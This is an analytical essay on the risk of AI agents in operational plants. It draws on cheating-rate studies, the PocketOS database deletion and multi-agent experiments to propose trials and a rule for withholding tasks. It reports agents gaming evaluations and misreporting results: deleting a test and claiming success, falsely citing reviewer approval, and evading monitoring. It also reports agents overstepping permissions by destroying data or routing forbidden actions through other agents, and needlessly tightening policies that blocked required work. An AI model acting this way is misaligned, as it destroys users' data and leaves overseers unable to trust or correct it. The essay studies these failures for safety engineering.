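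In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published cheating rates for AI agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. The choice of model clearly matters, although the exact figures are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

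In one scenario that closely resembles operational work, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Even so, a cheating rate doesn't measure how often agents cause operational accidents. It leaves out honest mistakes, so an agent that misdiagnosed every broken pump could still score zero. It also includes shortcuts that would harm nobody. The average gives each scenario the same weight, although a waterworks may change its chlorine dose ten times a day and shut an outlet once a year. The rate also doesn't account for the alarms, people and shutdown systems around the agent, which affect whether a wrong command becomes an accident.

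The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations. According to its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably report it. An operator should therefore judge a trial by checking the state of the equipment afterwards with independent instruments.

In real use, agents fail at a rate in the same general range as the better models do in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions (roughly 170) and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. Some agents added changes to a project's main code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. One deleted a test it could not convert, then reported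 that it had converted the whole set. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research organisation's own work, so the rates may not hold for other companies and are even less likely to hold for plants.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

The most widely reported agent accident of 2026 happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates it to 24 April. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a problem with login credentials.

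The fullest technical account comes from Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, such as ones limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab admits that its process did not make clear which one to choose. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains and would never have stored it if it had known the token could also delete live data.

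The agent used the token to send a single command that deleted the storage volume holding the live database. If a person had deleted the volume from Railway's website, Railway would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. The agent sent its command through an older software interface, which deleted the volume immediately without asking for confirmation. The whole incident took nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.

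The backups disappeared from view along with the database. Crane believed the newest recoverable one was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered the database and all the customer's data. He adds that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of a disaster at its data centre, but does not say whether the recovery relied on them. Mallett reports a 30-hour outage and a recovery two days after the deletion.

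Afterwards the agent wrote a confession. The version quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* includes the line "I guessed instead of verifying." This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything when asked. The command and the token's permissions are better evidence.

The accident has some features of a system accident in Perrow's sense. An overly powerful token, a route without a delay and backups tied to the live volume had all done little harm until the agent's wrong guess combined them. But Railway had already built the 48-hour delay for its website, so its staff knew that people delete things by mistake. It has now added the delay to the older route too, which works without any improvement to the agent. Under the comparison of times, the same command is now loosely rather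 than tightly coupled, provided that someone checks for deletions at least every two days.

Much of this detail comes from two companies that each had reasons to blame the other or the agent. Public registers give even less detail. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. A researcher who counted accidents from such summaries would record a permanent loss that did not happen.

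Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a larger collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Of these, 622 involved destructive actions. The collectors have not verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a task that went well.

Like the industrial accident databases, the collection doesn't record how many jobs ended without trouble. The 622 destructive actions would mean a rate of about 1 in 1,600 if they came from a million jobs, but about 1 in 1.6 million if they came from a billion. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend using such reports to classify causes and not giving a rate until someone has recorded the exposure, such as hours of work or commands sent.

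### How many clean trials are enough

An operator can measure an agent's failure rate per run by running its own trials, but measuring a low rate takes many trials. Suppose an agent fails in 0.8 per cent of runs and the runs are independent. In 500 runs, the operator should expect 500 × 0.008 = 4 failures, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. An agent that does a task ten times a day completes 500 runs in fifty days.

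A clean record is less reassuring than it looks. An agent with a failure rate of *p* has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, which gives a simple rule:

*after n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n*

Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

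The international standard IEC 61508 indicates how low a failure rate hazardous industries may require. It covers safety functions, such as those of a safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system whose only purpose is to bring a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. For a function needed no more than once a year, the standard defines four safety integrity levels by the average probability that the function fails dangerously when it is needed. The last column below applies the 3/*n* rule and is not part of the standard.

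| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Clean trials needed to show the upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

For a function in frequent or continuous use, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. Even level 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. An agent would have to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure to show this. The standard also has requirements for how engineers design and check the system, so trials without a failure would not be enough by themselves, however many there were.

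Most operational tasks are not safety functions, and an agent that reschedules maintenance does not need a safety integrity level. Its mistakes can still add to the demands on systems that have one. Suppose an agent sends four dangerous commands a year, and a level 2 shutdown system stops all but 1 in 100 of them. One would get through about every 25 years. The table's levels also assume no more than one demand a year, so engineers would have to reassess the shutdown system before the agent started work.

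### When earlier trials stop counting

The 3/*n* rule holds only for the mix of situations in the trials. If storms make up 1 per cent of 3,000 trials without a failure, the agent has handled only 30 storms. The upper bound for its failure rate in a storm is then 3/30, or 10 per cent, even though the bound for all trials together is 0.1 per cent. The operator has to stage more storms to lower the storm bound, because repeating one dry-weather dose change thousands of times would not affect it.

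Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about reliability also stops being valid when someone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it consults. The operator then has to retest whatever the change affects. If a supplier replaces the model every four months and the agent does a task ten times a day, it will complete about 1,200 runs between updates. Even if all of them succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate never falls below about 1 in 400. The new model may well be better, but the operator can't establish that from the old model's runs.

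A simulator can help get around this, because software can run thousands of trials overnight and repeat them after every update. Few employers could test their staff so thoroughly. But the results are only as reliable as the simulator, and its builders will probably leave out the same odd connections they overlooked when they designed the plant.

An agent may also behave differently when it works with other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Among those that saw a cheat pass the check, 94 per cent cheated too. On a new problem, with no earlier work to look at, 70 per cent still cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen a cheat before.

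These agents did not operate plants, but the result still casts doubt on trials in which an agent works alone. A record of 3,000 clean solo runs may be weak evidence of how the same agent will behave once it can read a log that other agents write to. If several agents will share the work, the trials should include all of them. Failures may then come in groups, which would violate the rule's assumption that they are independent.

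### Comparison with people

People make mistakes too, so an agent can be worth using without being perfect. Engineers who assess hazardous plants often start from generic human error rates, such as those in the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the British ergonomist J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s. The technique gives an error rate of 0.003, or 3 in 1,000 attempts, for putting a system into a new state by following a procedure with some checking, and 0.16 for a complex task that requires a high level of understanding and skill. Engineers adjust these planning estimates for conditions such as time pressure and poor displays.

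At an error rate of 0.3 per cent, staff who followed a procedure 500 times would make 1.5 errors on average and have a 78 per cent chance of making at least one. That is fewer than the four failures expected at 0.8 per cent, but the two rates count different things. The gap is narrower on complicated work, where the best agents in the Princeton study failed about one task in five and people are estimated to fail about one in six. The tasks and definitions of failure differ here too, and the figures are too rough to show that either agents or people do better.

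The number of errors an agent makes depends on how many commands it sends as well as its error rate. An agent that errs half as often as a person but sends ten times as many commands will make five times as many errors. Abdelwahab also thinks that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to carry on and sometimes make things worse. He gives no figures for this, but it would be easy to check in a trial.

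The carrier crews set a much higher standard. The USS Enterprise had no recorded loss of an aircraft from a wrong cable setting in 250,000 landings. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the loss rate is about 1 in 83,000 landings. This is the record of a whole crew, in which up to a dozen people listened for errors. Individual sailors must have made mistakes far more often. An operator who replaces such a crew with an agent should compare the agent with the whole crew, whose members correct one another's work.

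The fairest test would give the agent and the current staff the same faults on the same simulator. The operator would count the dangerous commands each issued and measure how long each took to correct them. A few dozen cases might be enough for sorting incident reports that a person reads before acting, but changing a chlorine dose would require far more, and a large share of those should involve storms.

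## Whether agents tie separate systems more tightly together

Testing an agent and the current staff on the same simulator shows how well each does one job at one plant, but not whether the agent has connected that plant to systems that used to fail separately. Many organisations' systems are only loosely connected, though nobody planned it. For example, a fault in a waterworks' billing software cannot reach the pumps if the two departments only exchange an occasional email.

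Government security agencies have warned that agents may bring a "tighter coupling of actions". An agent could tighten coupling by holding permissions in several systems, running on the same model as agents elsewhere, acting on another agent's output, or leaving people less time to step in. The evidence for these effects varies considerably, and agents could also loosen coupling.

### One agent with access to several systems

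Suppose the invented waterworks gives one agent access to its maintenance calendar, chlorine controls, stock list, billing system and staff email. The agent can then read something in any of these five systems and act on it in any other, even though no cable or program joins them. An error could therefore cross between systems by 5 × 4 = 20 one-way routes, and a sixth system would add ten more. For example, if a customer emails about a strong smell of chlorine that comes from their new garden hose, the agent might lower the dose for the whole town.

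An employee with five passwords has the same twenty routes available, but normally uses only a few of them, and slowly. A script that joins two systems is fast but uses only the route its programmer wrote. An agent may take any route that seems to help with the job, as fast as a script does.

The PocketOS deletion happened in roughly this way, because a token created for work on web domains also let the agent reach the live database. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from July 2026. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory. A second agent, working under the first, issued a delete command that destroyed most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the loss to an agent that had access to the whole file system, although the user's request had not authorised that access.

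Giving each agent narrower permissions helps, but an agent can get round its limits by asking another to act for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks permission for an action asking a second agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. Where agents can launch other agents, the first might also create a new one to take the forbidden action. If someone withdraws a permission partway through a long job, the change has to interrupt the agents, because a check at the start would miss it.

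This section describes possible failures and doesn't estimate how often they occur. The two deletions show that wide permissions can be destructive, but both destroyed computer files, and nobody has recorded how many agents hold similar permissions without causing trouble. An operator can still check its own plant without that figure. It can list every system the agent can read and every system it can change, then check for each pair whether the agent's work requires a route from the first to the second.

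### Many operators, one model

Agents that never communicate can still fail together if they run on the same model. Scharre made this point about fleets of weapons with identical software, and it applies equally to two waterworks that buy the same agent. It also applies within one plant when a second agent running on the same model checks the first.

Engineers estimate such common-cause failures with what they call the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two checkers fails with probability *p*, and a share *b* of those failures has a cause that affects both. Then

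*chance that both fail ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²*

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that two separate failures coincide. With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.3, the terms are 0.003 and about 0.00005, so both checkers fail about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the checkers were independent, both would fail 0.01 per cent of the time (0.01²). They therefore fail together about 30 times as often as an operator who assumed independence would expect.

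A third checker that shares the same causes of failure barely helps, because it reduces only the second term, which was already very small. Lowering *b* to 0.1 would cut the chance of a joint failure to about 0.11 per cent. An operator therefore gains more from adding a different kind of checker, such as an instrument or a person, than from adding another copy of the agent.

The 0.3 is only an illustration, and two copies of one model can share far more of their failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, sometimes with both using the same model and sometimes not. When both used mistral-small-24b, a fairly small model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions where at least one failed. If the two failed equally often, each failed on about 95 per cent of the missions where the other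 did. In the formula, *b* would then be about 0.95, and the second agent would catch only about one error in twenty.

Some of that overlap may come from the first agent's mistakes reaching the second, rather than from a shared blind spot. But using a different model for one of the two agents significantly reduced the overlap, here and in two other arrangements, so sharing a model explains at least part of it. Choosing that model from a different vendor did not significantly reduce the overlap further. Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite an experiment with three agents that used different statistical methods rather than language models. The agents' joint error rate was still about 3.5 times what it would be if their errors were independent, perhaps because some cases are hard for any method.

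It is also hard to tell from vendors' names whether two models are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of test questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two. More accurate models were also more likely to agree when both were wrong. Progress may therefore lower *p* while raising *b*. Suppose *p* falls from 0.01 to 0.002 and *b* rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Each checker then fails one-fifth as often, but the pair's failure rate falls by less than half.

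Agreement on wrong answers can mislead, because almost every model is prone to certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes correcting for this by comparing how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often they would be expected to, given their error rates and the answers other models chose for the same question.

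In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 1 would mean that the errors always moved together. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, to (1 + 2*r*)/3 of its original value. That is 85 per cent at the models' average correlation of 0.77, and 47 per cent at 0.2, the middle of the human range. Averaging three models' forecasts therefore reduces the spread of errors much less than averaging three people's.

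This probably overstates the models' shared faults. If two perfect forecasters both gave an event a 10 per cent chance and it happened, their errors would be identical although neither had made a mistake. GPT-4o is also an old model now. The comparison with people still suggests that models resemble one another more than human experts do.

Shared errors do the most damage when organisations rely on one another for help. Suppose 100 waterworks each use an agent that fails on 1 per cent of days. On average, one waterworks has a failure each day, whatever the causes. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is below one in ten million, and neighbours can lend staff and water tankers. If 30 per cent of each agent's failures come from a cause that affects every waterworks at once, all 100 fail together about once a year, and none can help the others.

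That scenario is deliberately harsh, since few causes would affect every site on the same day. A faulty model update might do so. Cloud computing has a similar weakness, as a fault at Amazon's cloud service showed in October 2025.

### Agents that act on each other's outputs

When one agent gives work to another, part of the instruction may get lost. Xu and colleagues tested this with 600 simulated office tasks in which the user asked for preparatory work and reserved the final step. For example, an agent might be asked to draft a medical referral letter but leave the faxing to the user, or to check supplier payments without issuing any. The agents had tools for both the permitted and the reserved steps, and nobody tried to trick them.

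The researchers gave the same tasks to single agents, teams of equals, and teams under one to three levels of supervising agents. The figures are averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 85% | 0.4% |
| Two to eight equals | 86% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 94% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98% | 11.7% |
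| Three levels | 99% | 19.8% |

Supervision made the agents more productive but also much more likely to take unauthorised actions. The third level of supervision barely increased the work completed, but it raised the rate of unauthorised actions by another eight percentage points. Team size doesn't explain this, because teams of eight agents with equal rank took unauthorised actions no more often than teams of two. However, teams with more levels also handed off work and used tools more often, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of adding levels.

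Even in teams with three levels, more than seven in ten losses of the user's limit occurred at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. The extra levels mainly gave agents more occasions to act without the limit. Losing the limit tightens coupling because a reserved step makes the work wait until a person has looked at it. If the instructions no longer include the reservation, the work continues without that wait, and the person may not know.

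The choice of model made a large difference. Teams made up only of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in at most 1.5 per cent of tasks. Another AI model judged that these teams lost or weakened the user's limit in about 45 per cent of runs, but the agents at the end of the chain still mostly avoided unauthorised actions. Supervised teams in which Sol led cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents overstepped in an average of 24.9 per cent of tasks, compared with about 9 per cent for teams of Nano alone. A company that tests only the strong model and then adds cheaper agents to save money will therefore not know how often the combined system oversteps.

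Xu and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to check each action against the user's original request, which they stored outside the team. This reduced unauthorised actions in every combination of models and lowered the share of work completed by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second, passing a written policy down the chain, stopped the unauthorised actions but also blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the steps that the tasks required, because agents kept tightening the policy as they passed it on.

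Agents can pass on mistakes as well as permissions. According to Pan and colleagues, the way mistakes spread depends on how the team is organized. A chain of agents may lose evidence through repeated summaries, a coordinator becomes a single point of failure, and a group in which all the agents communicate with each other may settle on a false consensus. Vaid's experiments, in which cheating spread from one agent to its teammates, suggest that bad habits can spread too.

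At the waterworks, for example, a weather agent might wrongly forecast a storm. The dosing agent would raise the chlorine in preparation, the stock agent would order more as supplies ran down, and the maintenance agent would postpone an inspection to keep all three pumps ready. Each of these three agents would have responded sensibly to the information it received, but staff would have three decisions to reverse once they noticed the forecast was wrong. The experiments make such a chain plausible, but they used simulated tasks and don't show how often it would happen in a plant.

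### Speed and the outages of November 2026

An agent can tighten coupling just by acting quickly. If it sends ten commands before anyone has read the first, people have ten to undo. Automated trading has already produced large losses in minutes. AI can also leave staff short of time without sending any commands. When it finds security flaws faster than staff can test the fixes, they have to leave known flaws open or install fixes in a hurry.

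Some officials and executives blamed this pressure for some of the US outages in November 2026. Hanson's *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026) and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) describe what failed and how each organisation explained it.

| Date | What failed | The organisation's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
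| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email service, for most of a day | A defect from a July fix, a surge of traffic, and nearly 14 per cent of capacity already out of service |
| 13 November | Flight departures nationwide, for more than four hours | A flood of data in the air traffic network |
| 16 November | Online banking at JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
| 17 November (date of statement) | A classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |
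| Same week | Several Apple services | An internal update |

The halt to flights looks much like a system accident. Instability spread through 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft en route, and operators cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the halt. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), blamed two types of router that could not work together. It said replacing a copper circuit with fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

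ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that the FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, instead blamed a poor installation. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes the equipment maker HPE as insisting that its device worked exactly as the installer had configured it. None of these accounts involves an AI agent, and all of them could be partly true, because parts that each follow their settings can still fail together.

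The reports that do involve AI concern the banks and the NSA. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that three people familiar with private talks told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, got much the same explanation from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, a senior member of the Senate intelligence committee.

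Officials claimed less on the record. *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (IANS, 2026) reports that the NSA's statement mentioned scheduled routine maintenance and did not attribute the disruption to AI, and that Warner called his assessment preliminary. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that security officials who testified to a House committee also pointed to routine maintenance and patching. "Routine maintenance" and "rushed patches" may describe the same work, because installing security fixes is a normal part of maintenance. But the link to AI still rests on second-hand accounts.

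The pressure to patch is easier to document. Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. A hypothetical team with 170 hours a month for testing could spend an hour on each fix if there were 170, but only about seven minutes on each if there were 1,400.

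In these reports, AI found the flaws and people installed the fixes in a hurry. None describes an agent patching a live system on its own. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing, but a Microsoft executive ruled out AI tools as the cause of that company's outage.

Several people doubted that the outages were connected. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said they were separate and associated with maintenance and technical changes, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said each had a different cause. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that cascading failures are decades old and have nothing to do with AI writing code. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, complained to ABC News that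 nobody had fully explained the outages.

Separate outages can still have an underlying pressure in common. There is little sign of this at Microsoft and the FAA, since one outage came from a four-month-old defect and the other from work to replace old wiring. Hurried patching is a plausible common pressure at the banks and the NSA, but it is unproven.

Delaying patches is risky too, because attackers can use AI to exploit flaws that stay open. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He hopes the number of fixes will peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying software, which would make this particular pressure temporary.

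### How agents could loosen coupling

Agents could supply the spare time, labour and alternative methods that make a system loosely coupled.

Diagnosis is the clearest case. In the waterworks example, staff needed 60 minutes to stop a wrong chlorine dose, including 20 to find the cause, but the dose did harm after 50. If an agent that could read the instruments but not send commands found the cause in two minutes, the total would fall to 42 minutes and the task would become loosely coupled. That gain disappears if staff need more than eight minutes to check the agent's answer. The agent has to be this quick even in a storm.

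The halt to flights suggests that quick diagnosis can be valuable. The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked two sites, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, complained that the contractor had taken too long to find and contain the problem. Bedford told Congress that technical problems had begun as early as 21 October, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). An agent that read the network's logs continuously might have found the flood within minutes, or noticed the earlier trouble during the 23 days before the halt. Nobody has tested this, and the early signs may have looked like ordinary faults.

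Agents could also do much of the testing that people had no time for in November. They could install each of the 1,400 fixes on a copy of the system overnight, and people could then study the ones that broke something. Arun Sundararajan, also of New York University, told ABC News that finding flaws had improved dramatically but correcting them had not sped up as much. Agents that test fixes would narrow that gap. However, the copy has to resemble the real system. Microsoft's load tests missed the July defect partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware.

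An agent may also be able to improvise substitutes that the designers did not provide. If a chemical supplier's ordering system goes down, for example, the agent could find last month's order and email the same order again. But the agent at PocketOS was also improvising when it found a way past its login problem. Whether a substitute adds slack or does damage depends largely on what the agent has permission to try.

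Recovery is also a promising task for agents, because much of it is repetitive work on computers. Pan and colleagues cite STRATUS, a 2025 system in which several agents repair faults in cloud software under a rule that no repair may leave the service worse off. But speed can cause harm here too. Microsoft's servers were overwhelmed as they tried to recover, and the FAA was flooded with roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. If hundreds of agents notice an outage and all reconnect in the same second, they may prolong it.

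Managers decide whether any of this slack lasts. A waterworks that saves 18 minutes on diagnosis can keep them as a margin or cut the night shift. David Woods told Walker that organisations are pushing complex systems to run faster and cheaper while cutting tests and cross-checks. If staff leave and the agent then stops working, the plant has less slack than it had before installing the agent.

The possible benefits are therefore as real as the dangers, but the evidence for them is mostly reasoning and examples, like the evidence about wide permissions. One advantage of diagnosing faults and testing fixes on a copy is that neither requires permission to change the live system.

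### What would settle the question

An operator could find out which effect is stronger by recording a margin for each fault: the time until harm minus the time people needed to notice, diagnose and undo the fault. Margins should grow after agents are introduced if they loosen coupling, and shrink if they tighten it. When staff stop a fault in time, the operator has to estimate when harm would have begun, and should use the same method for faults before and after the agents' introduction.

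Margins don't show how far a fault spreads. For this, Pan and colleagues describe a model that researchers used on the perception software of self-driving cars. They injected errors into some parts in a simulator and watched the others. The model splits each part's error rate in two:

*error rate of a part = its own baseline rate + the rate triggered by recent errors in other parts*

Models without the second term described the errors less well. An operator could split faults in dosing, pumping and billing the same way. If the rate of triggered faults rose after an agent gained access to all three systems, the agent would have tightened the coupling between them, even if the total number of faults fell.

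The two measures may give opposite results, because agents might give staff more time to deal with everyday faults while making a rare fault spread further. The operator would then have a few large problems instead of many small ones, and an average over all incidents would not show this.

Operators that use the same model could measure how often errors coincide by staging identical faults at several sites and counting how often two agents fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues show why joint failures are worth measuring directly. If an operator knows only how often each of four agents succeeds, and the average is 75 per cent or less, it cannot guarantee that all four will ever succeed on the same job. By also measuring how agents succeeded and failed together, the researchers could guarantee a higher success rate for the whole chain, about 25 per cent with ten such measurements and 41 per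 cent with fourteen.

To test whether agents tie systems more tightly together, researchers could randomly choose which of a group of similar sites get the agent first, then stage the same faults at all of them. The faults would need to be staged because real disasters are too rare to settle the question within a few years. Simply comparing the years before and after agents arrive would be weak evidence, because equipment, staffing and the number of patches also change.

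Researchers would also have to choose in advance what to count. Downdetector, which collects user reports of problems, received nearly six million US reports in the week to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet it recorded only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five. Someone could have used the same data to argue either that systems were failing more often or that they were failing less often.

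Existing records are not enough to establish whether agents tie separate systems more tightly together. Pan and colleagues found no long-running field log that combines agents' failures with their exposure, handoffs and connections. No US federal agency has published an account that examines the November outages together, and the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents, has had no members since January 2025. On 17 November two members of Congress proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to determine the root causes of such incidents. Its investigations could show how a fault spread from one system to another, but measuring how often agents stop faults from spreading would also require operators to report faults that did no harm.

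## Choosing between a ban, human approval and free use

Operators have to decide what their agents may do long before the findings of any such investigation are published. Ratings of complexity and coupling help with that decision but don't settle it. Failure in a complex, tightly coupled task can do nothing worse than delay an invoice, and a task that is dangerous for an agent to do can be even more dangerous when left to the overworked people who do it now. Perrow had the same difficulty with whole technologies and drew a second chart to deal with it.

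### Perrow's three classes

Ohio University's *Book Review* describes this chart, on which Perrow drew curves to separate technologies into three classes. One axis is a technology's potential for catastrophe from system accidents and component failures combined. The other is the cost of alternatives, meaning what it would take to get the same benefit another way.

| Class | Where it lies on the chart | Perrow's examples |
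| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandon | High potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat less risk, or more expensive alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low risk, costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety |

Even Perrow did not judge technologies by complexity and coupling alone. His first chart puts chemical plants in the complex, tightly coupled quarter with nuclear plants, yet he would keep chemical plants. He presumably thought them too hard to replace, and he expected their worst accidents to kill hundreds of people rather than thousands.

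A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* quotes the assumptions behind the chart. Perrow counted more than 100 deaths among passengers or other users as a catastrophe, and wrote that a threshold of 200 would not change his analysis. He left out deaths among a system's operators. He called his weighing of the economics "impressionistic", and the reviewer called it "vague and superficial". For example, Perrow conceded that giving up nuclear power would cause serious economic disruption, but thought this might be better than contaminating a populated area. He gave no figures for either outcome.

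A more damaging criticism is that Perrow suggested replacing reactors with solar power or safe coal-fired plants but left out the daily harm from coal smoke, because his definition of an accident excludes ordinary pollution. In *Beyond Body Counts*, a 1984 review, Kelman observed that cars and mines killed people every year, while nuclear power had yet to kill anyone. He also wondered how far engineers could uncouple a reactor's core from the parts where failures occur.

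Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow's first chart compares only how likely accidents are and ignores their consequences. A bakery can have as many unexpected interactions as a refinery without exploding. They add that commercial aircraft, which Perrow placed in the dangerous quarter of the chart, have very few accidents, while mining, which he placed low on the chart, has always been dangerous. Perrow's second chart avoids part of this criticism because it includes the potential for catastrophe. After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) still held that some systems are too dangerous to exist.

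His method works better for tasks than for technologies because the alternative is much cheaper. A country that abandons nuclear power has to build other power stations, while an operator that withholds a task from an agent usually just asks the people who did it last year to continue.

### Six inputs and three outcomes

The operator assigns each task to one of three classes. If the operator withholds a task, the agent has no means of sending the commands for it, though it may still read the instruments and give advice. If the operator allows the task with approval, the agent prepares each command and a person must approve it before it is sent. If the operator allows the task outright, the agent sends the commands itself and staff check the results later.

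The operator considers six inputs in this order:

1. **Worst credible outcome.** This is the worst harm a wrong or missing command could do if the safeguards did not work. It includes everything the agent could do before anyone noticed, at every site that runs the same model.
2. **Reversibility.** Staff can call back a maintenance crew, but they cannot call back water that people have drunk.
3. **Complexity**, from the eight signs.
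4. **Coupling**, from the comparison of times.
5. **Evidence of reliability**, from trials that include the difficult conditions.
6. **Cost of doing without the agent**, compared with the best alternative, such as the present staff or a simple automatic device.

An outcome can be credible even though it has never happened. Perrow reports that after the Bhopal disaster, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind and people living nearby who get no warning.

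The first four inputs describe the plant and the command, so a better model hardly changes them. Reliability comes fifth so that nobody can use a high success rate to justify an unacceptable outcome. Cost comes last because people who already want to use the agent can inflate it most easily.

| Worst credible outcome | Can people undo it in time? | Interactions | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
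| Minor | Yes or no | Linear or complex | Allow, once trials show an acceptable failure rate |
| Serious | No: irreversible or tightly coupled | Linear or complex | Withhold |
| Serious | Yes: reversible and loosely coupled | Complex | Allow with approval |
| Serious | Yes: reversible and loosely coupled | Linear | Allow with approval, then outright once trials meet the limit |

Complex tasks keep their approver however well the trials go, because trials cover only the situations someone thought of staging.

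How much the operator would lose by not using the agent can then change the answer. If the loss would be small, the operator has no reason to accept a serious risk and can withhold the task. If it would be large, the operator should first look for a change to the plant that would move the task to another row. Without such a change, overriding a "withhold" requires evidence that people do the task worse than the agent.

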